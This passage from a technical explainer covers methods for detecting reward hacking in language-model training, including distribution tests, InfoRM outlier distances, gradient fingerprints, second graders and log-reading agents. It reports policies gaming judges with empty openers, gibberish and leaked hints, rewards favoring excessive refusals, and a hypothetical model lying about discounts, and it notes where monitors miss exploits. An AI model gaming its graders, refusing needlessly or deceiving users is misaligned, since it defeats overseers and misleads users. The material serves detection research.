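Some training software clips rewards before the optimizer uses them, which can remove the evidence. If the software replaced every score above 3 in the example with 3, about 22 scores would equal 3, compared with an expected 1.4 without the exploit. Counting the scores at the limit would still clearly reveal the cluster, but a tail estimate would no longer be very informative.

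With a limit of 0.3, one of the settings Zheng and colleagues tried, about 404 scores would be at the limit with the exploit and 391 without it. Random variation could easily explain a difference of 13.

### Tests for yes-or-no judges

None of these tests works directly on a judge that gives only 0 or 1, because its reward distribution shows only the acceptance rate. Two additions could recover some of the missing information, but both still need testing on training runs.

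The first is to record one simple property of each response, such as its length or type, and compare acceptance rates between groups. In the invented batch near the start, the judge accepted 36 of 40 openers with no content and 564 of 960 worked solutions. If the two true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference would be

√[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/40 + 1/960)] = 0.079.

The observed difference is 0.90 − 0.59 = 0.31, or about four standard errors.

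Length is easy to measure, and a developer should check both very short and very long responses. One policy trained by Huang and colleagues exploited its judge with single symbols and with long strings of gibberish. A high acceptance rate for short responses may be harmless, because easy problems often have short solutions. Comparing responses to the same problem would reduce the risk of a false alarm. Trying many ways of grouping the responses makes false alarms more likely, as testing at every step does.

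The second addition is to record how strongly the judge favored its verdict. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a developer with access to those probabilities can calculate

log-odds = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

at the point where the judge gives its verdict. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. The log-odds have no fixed upper limit, so they avoid the crowding near 1 that misled the toxicity fits. One could then count extreme values or fit mixtures, as with a reward model.

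However, an exploit won't necessarily have the highest log-odds. The judge might accept an empty answer with less confidence than a correct solution, which would put the exploits in the middle of the distribution, so developers should look for a new group anywhere on the scale. The method is also less useful for a judge that reasons before its verdict. Once such a judge has written that an answer matches the reference, it may be almost certain to say yes, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

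## Tests that use responses, internal representations or a second grader

Tests that use only the scores can reveal a cluster like the 20 responses in the running example, but they can't show whether it is an exploit or a real improvement. To find out, a developer needs information from the text of the responses, the models' internal representations or a second grader.

### Distances inside a reward model

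Miao and colleagues built InfoRM, a reward model that compresses the network's last internal state for each response, usually thousands of numbers, to 128 or 256. A small network then calculates the reward from those numbers alone.

For each number, InfoRM outputs a mean and a standard deviation, then draws a random value from that normal distribution. Training maximizes

log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β × KL,

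where KL measures how far these distributions are from standard normal ones, added up over the two responses. If every response had the same standard normal distribution, the numbers would carry no information and the penalty would be zero. A feature of the text therefore survives compression only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty. This removes irrelevant details, but it can't remove a misleading feature that really does predict the annotators' choices.

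To look for hacked responses, Miao and colleagues calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the compressed representations of the starting policy's responses. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response with representation s is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

If the numbers are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of their squared distances from their means, with each distance measured in standard deviations. If the starting policy's representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers. The p-value is the probability that an ordinary response would be at least as far away.

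Suppose there are only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. With two numbers, the p-value is e^(−D²/2).

| Response | Representation | Straight-line distance | D² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 4 | 0.14 |
| B | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 16 | 0.0003 |

B is closer to the center than A but much more unusual, because ordinary responses hardly vary in B's direction. Miao and colleagues found that on one dataset, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from the rest, but straight-line and cosine distances did not.

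The summary measure is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. About 1% should fall below this level by chance, so 1,000 responses from an unchanged policy would produce about 10 outliers, give or take 3. If 60 of 1,000 responses are outliers after training, chance can't explain most of them.

#### Results

The responses that GPT-4 labeled as hacked lay well away from the starting policy's responses across four language models and 15 datasets. Miao and colleagues also tracked the share of outliers during training, for all four models on three of the datasets and for Llama 2 7B on all 15. When policies were trained against an ordinary reward model, the share started low and rose sharply as hacked responses appeared. On two datasets, stopping training at that point gave better policies than using a KL penalty.

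InfoRM can monitor a run without providing the reward, as it did for those policies. But the test needs InfoRM's representations. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations were not a reliable sign of hacking.

#### The normality assumption

The p-values are accurate only if the starting policy's representations are close to normally distributed. Miao and colleagues enforce this by discarding responses that are too far from the center. Computing the mean and covariance from only the remaining responses would make the estimated spread too small. In one dimension, discarding normally distributed values more than two standard deviations from the mean reduces the standard deviation to 0.88 of its original value. A test meant to flag 1% of ordinary values would then flag 2.3%.

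Having too few starting responses causes a larger error. With 128 normally distributed numbers per response, the same test would flag roughly 14% of new ordinary responses if the covariance matrix were estimated from 1,000 starting responses, and close to 1% if it were estimated from 20,000.

These errors raise the share of outliers from the start, so they can't easily explain a sudden rise during training. A developer can avoid both errors by setting aside some of the starting policy's responses, calculating their distances, and flagging new responses that are farther away than 99% of them.

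The test can also miss exploits. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses and must exceed about 168 to be significant at the 1% level. An exploit that shifts one number by four standard deviations adds only 16 to the average, so the test would flag it about one time in ten.

#### What GPT-4 counted as hacking

GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. The prompt contained the question and the response but not the reward, so a label doesn't establish that the reward model overrated the response. Other faults, such as a confident false statement, could go unlabeled.

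Distance doesn't measure quality either. In these experiments, normal responses from the trained policies stayed close to those from the starting policy. But most of the prompts were general requests or safety questions, which the starting policy could already answer reasonably well. A policy that learned to solve problems it could never solve before might also produce unusual representations.

#### Using the distance as a penalty

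Miao and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance to prevent hacking, by subtracting 0.1 times the distance from each reward. With Llama 2 7B and prompts about harmful topics, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with this penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16.3%. The rest were ties. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the difference was small (28.2% against 24.2%).

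Using the distance in the reward makes it less useful for monitoring. The policy now earns more reward for responses with ordinary InfoRM representations, so a low share of outliers is weaker evidence that the responses are good.

### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which examines the policy's own computations. The method is based on the idea that taking a shortcut and solving a problem involve different computations, even when the written reasoning looks similar. For each response, the method computes a gradient, which describes how the policy's weights would have to change to make that response more likely.

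A full gradient has one number for every weight in the model, so they reduce it in three steps:

1. They choose the five layers whose internal states differ most from those of the layer before.
2. They add a small set of trainable weights to each of these layers and calculate the gradient for those weights only.
3. They multiply the result by a fixed random matrix to get 1,024 numbers, then scale these to a total length of 1.

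They then sort the fingerprints into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest group center and moves each center to the average of its points. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest each center and labels them as hacked, honest or unclear. The group with the larger share of honest responses becomes the honest group. If d_hack and d_honest are a response's squared distances from the two centers, its hacking score is

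e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_honest)).

For example, squared distances of 0.4 from the hacking center and 0.9 from the honest one give a score of 0.62.

#### Detecting leaked answers and guesses

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the mathematics and coding tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the solution, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem presented as its problem ID. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions, which a policy can sometimes answer correctly by guessing.

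The researchers tested whether a policy had relied on a hint by replacing the hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as hacked if the policy succeeded with the correct hint but failed with the wrong one. For the logic questions, they used GPT-5 to check whether the reasoning supported the answer.

The table shows F1 scores in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected responses that are targets) and recall (the share of targets that the method selects). TRACE cuts off the reasoning at different points and measures how early the policy can give the rewarded answer. The text monitor is a language model that reads the question and the response.

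| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | About 80 | About 60 | About 40 |
| Code | About 80 | About 60 | About 10 |
| Mathematics, early in training | 76–77 | At most 53 | At most 43 |

The comparison gives gradient fingerprints some advantage, because that method used examples labeled by GPT-5.3. TRACE and the text monitors used no labeled examples, and the text monitors were much older Qwen2.5 models. Grouping the policy's internal states instead of its gradients gave F1 scores of 65% and 66% early in the mathematics run, so using gradients added about ten points.

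GPT-5.3's labels for individual responses were less reliable than its choice between groups. At one checkpoint in the coding run, it labeled every example it read from the better group as honest, but only 59% of that group passed the wrong-hint test. The responses nearest the center may have been more honest than the rest. GPT-5.3 still chose the better group, since fewer than 10% of the other group passed.

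#### When one group is very small

In the mathematics run, the F1 score fell to 16% by step 20, when 92% of responses were hacked. The researchers attribute the drop to K-means, which tends to form groups of similar size. This tendency could also cause errors when hacking first appears and few responses are hacked. In the running example, only 2% contain the exploit, so K-means with two groups might split the ordinary responses and leave the exploit inside one of the groups.

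The method is also slow. The researchers report an average of 2.8 minutes per response, or about 48 hours for 1,024 responses processed one at a time.

These results may not carry over to judges and reward models, because leaked answers and lucky guesses are not errors in a learned grader. A developer could notice a policy that writes only "{" without using gradients, so the method would be more useful for exploits that look like honest work, such as the fluent but wrong arithmetic solutions described earlier.

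### Checking a cluster with a second grader

A more direct test is to have a second grader regrade the suspicious responses. It should check responses both inside and outside the cluster, because overall agreement can hide a problem within the cluster.

In the invented batch near the start, the judge accepted 564 worked solutions and 36 openers with no content. Suppose a second grader also accepts 97% of those worked solutions but only two of the openers. It agrees with only 6% of the judge's acceptances in the cluster of openers, but this disagreement is easy to miss because it agrees with about 92% of the acceptances overall.

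A second reward model will normally give the highest-scoring responses somewhat lower scores, because their first scores partly reflect favorable errors that the second model won't always repeat. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.7 on ordinary responses, a response that scores six standard deviations above average on the first model should score about 4.2 standard deviations above average on the second. A cluster that scores only average on the second model is much more suspicious than one that scores 4 standard deviations above average. The adversarial search described earlier also used this kind of disagreement to find flaws.

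#### The cost of regular checks

A developer might check 200 random responses every ten steps, a smaller scale than the GPT-4o checks by Huang and colleagues. In a run of 300 steps with 256 responses each, that is 6,000 checks, about 8% of the number of responses the policy writes in training. At five minutes per check, a person would need 500 hours.

Even so, the average gold score might give little warning. With 200 responses, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. In the earlier growth model, the exploit makes up 10% of responses ten steps before it takes over. If the policy's accuracy were otherwise 55%, the exploit would lower it to 49.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

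Checking 20 responses from a suspected cluster and 20 others would take only 100 hours over the run (1,200 checks) and would provide much clearer evidence, but another test must find the cluster first. Some random checks are still necessary to catch exploits that don't produce unusual scores.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar way to use fewer expensive checks. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal states to detect lies. An expensive labeler judged the responses the classifier flagged, and a cheap labeler judged the rest. A reward model trained on these labels provided the reward for a new policy. With classifiers that caught 99% of lies, the share of undetected deceptive responses from the final policy fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters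 to 14% for one with 405 billion.

The researchers simulated both labelers, so the experiment doesn't show how well real experts would do. They also found that the classifier could raise far too many false alarms when its training data differed from the data it checked.

When exploits are rare, how many responses the second grader must check depends mostly on the detector's false alarms. If 2% of responses are exploits and a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 10% of ordinary responses, the second grader must check about 12% of all responses, and only one in six of those will be an exploit. If the detector flags half of the ordinary responses, it saves only about half of the checking.

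#### Graders with the same flaw

Agreement between two graders is weak evidence if both make the same mistake. Suppose the training judge accepts the response "Thought process:" on most problems. A second judge that accepts it on 5% of them will make the exploit obvious, but one that accepts it on 80% will usually agree with the training judge, and the developer may conclude that the policy has improved.

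Graders with the same base model, training data or rubric can share flaws. Using models from different companies helps only partly, since judges from several model families accepted the same empty openers. A developer should test a second judge on known tricks before relying on it.

A person can also read a few responses from the cluster. If ten randomly chosen responses are all worthless, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of a large cluster is worthless. This takes little effort when the fault is obvious, but judging difficult mathematics or medical advice would require an expert.

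#### Newly rewarded failures

A second grader may find many bad responses that the policy was already writing before training. To check whether training is rewarding such failures, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the *newly rewarded failure rate*. This is the share of the trained policy's responses that a gold judge labels as hacking, counting only prompts on which the trained policy earns a higher reward than the starting policy.

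Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts:

| Reward compared with the starting policy | Prompts | Hacked responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Same or lower | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Hacked responses make up 40% of the responses whose reward has risen (the newly rewarded failure rate), compared with 30% of all responses. This is a warning sign that training is reinforcing hacking.

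Yao and colleagues trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusals. With this reward, the gold judge labeled 42.6% of responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy as hacking, and 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter policy. For both policies, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall rate, both with this reward and with a better one that also checked for keywords from a reference answer. These rewards followed fixed rules, but the measure works equally well with a learned grader.

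The measure alone can't establish Yao and colleagues' conclusion that training actively created new failures. The starting policy might already have given a bad response to the same prompt, and training might only have changed it into a bad response that scores higher. Grading both responses would distinguish the two cases, because the failure is new only if the starting policy's response was good.

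The gold judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was much larger than any of the policies but came from the same model family, so it could share some of their blind spots. In a separate experiment on charts, it also graded responses during training, so it couldn't independently check its own errors there.

### Looking at the text

Response length can expose some exploits, such as the collapse into "Thought process:", but it wouldn't have exposed the use of leaked answers that Wang, Pham and colleagues studied. At one checkpoint in the mathematics run, hacked responses averaged 1,538 characters and honest ones 1,461, but at a later checkpoint the hacked responses were shorter.

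A developer can detect a template by counting how often responses start with the same few words. For example, the most common opener might rise from 2% of responses to 40%. As with length, the developer can then compare the rewards of responses with and without that opener.

Rules for known patterns also take little compute. Yao and colleagues count a response as a template refusal if it contains a refusal phrase and has at most 20 tokens. Like the detectors Lyu and colleagues used, such rules find only the patterns someone thought to include.

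#### An agent that reads training logs

A language model can look for patterns without a list of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and can run programs, to find when hacking began in the six runs with injected biases described earlier. It could see the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not how much of each total came from the bonus.

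The agent usually compares early and late responses, proposes a suspicious feature, and measures how common that feature is at different steps. It then narrows the search to the period when the feature began to spread. The table compares the reference onsets with the agent's estimates using Qwen3.5-plus.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Reference onset (step) | Agent's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
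| Health | Tone | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Words | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The errors total 120 steps, mostly from the format run, where the feature spread gradually. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

A simpler monitor used the same language model to read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the hacking in all three health runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help. Wang, Hao and colleagues think it failed because it judged each step separately. A friendly closing line, for example, looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when almost every late answer has it and few early ones do.

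The agent was better at identifying when an exploit began than at describing it. In the health run that rewarded self-praise, a version using another Qwen model placed the onset within one step of the reference but described the exploit as a formatting template. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong flaw. The agent cost about five cents per run, so a person could afford to run it several times and check the responses it cites.

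All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure how often the agent would falsely report hacking in a run without any. Each exploit also had a recognizable feature, and subtle factual errors with no shared wording would probably be harder to find.

#### A shared opener is not proof

Suppose a model that answers customers' questions begins nearly every response with "Unfortunately", and the company has told it to keep a planned discount secret. Grouping responses by their opening word would put the truthful response "Unfortunately, I can't discuss future prices" in the same cluster as the lie "Unfortunately, we have no discounts planned".

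Checking whether the responses are true would show how much of the cluster is deceptive, but not whether the grader overrates the opener. To test the opener, a developer can remove "Unfortunately" from some responses, add it to others, and rescore them all. If the word adds three points to truthful and false answers alike, the grader is rewarding the word itself. If the scores hardly change, the opener is probably just a habit, and any undeserved reward must come from something else in the responses.

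The edit can also change a score by making the sentence awkward. Replacing "Unfortunately" with "I'm sorry, but" in another set of responses would help separate the effect of that word from that of a polite opening.
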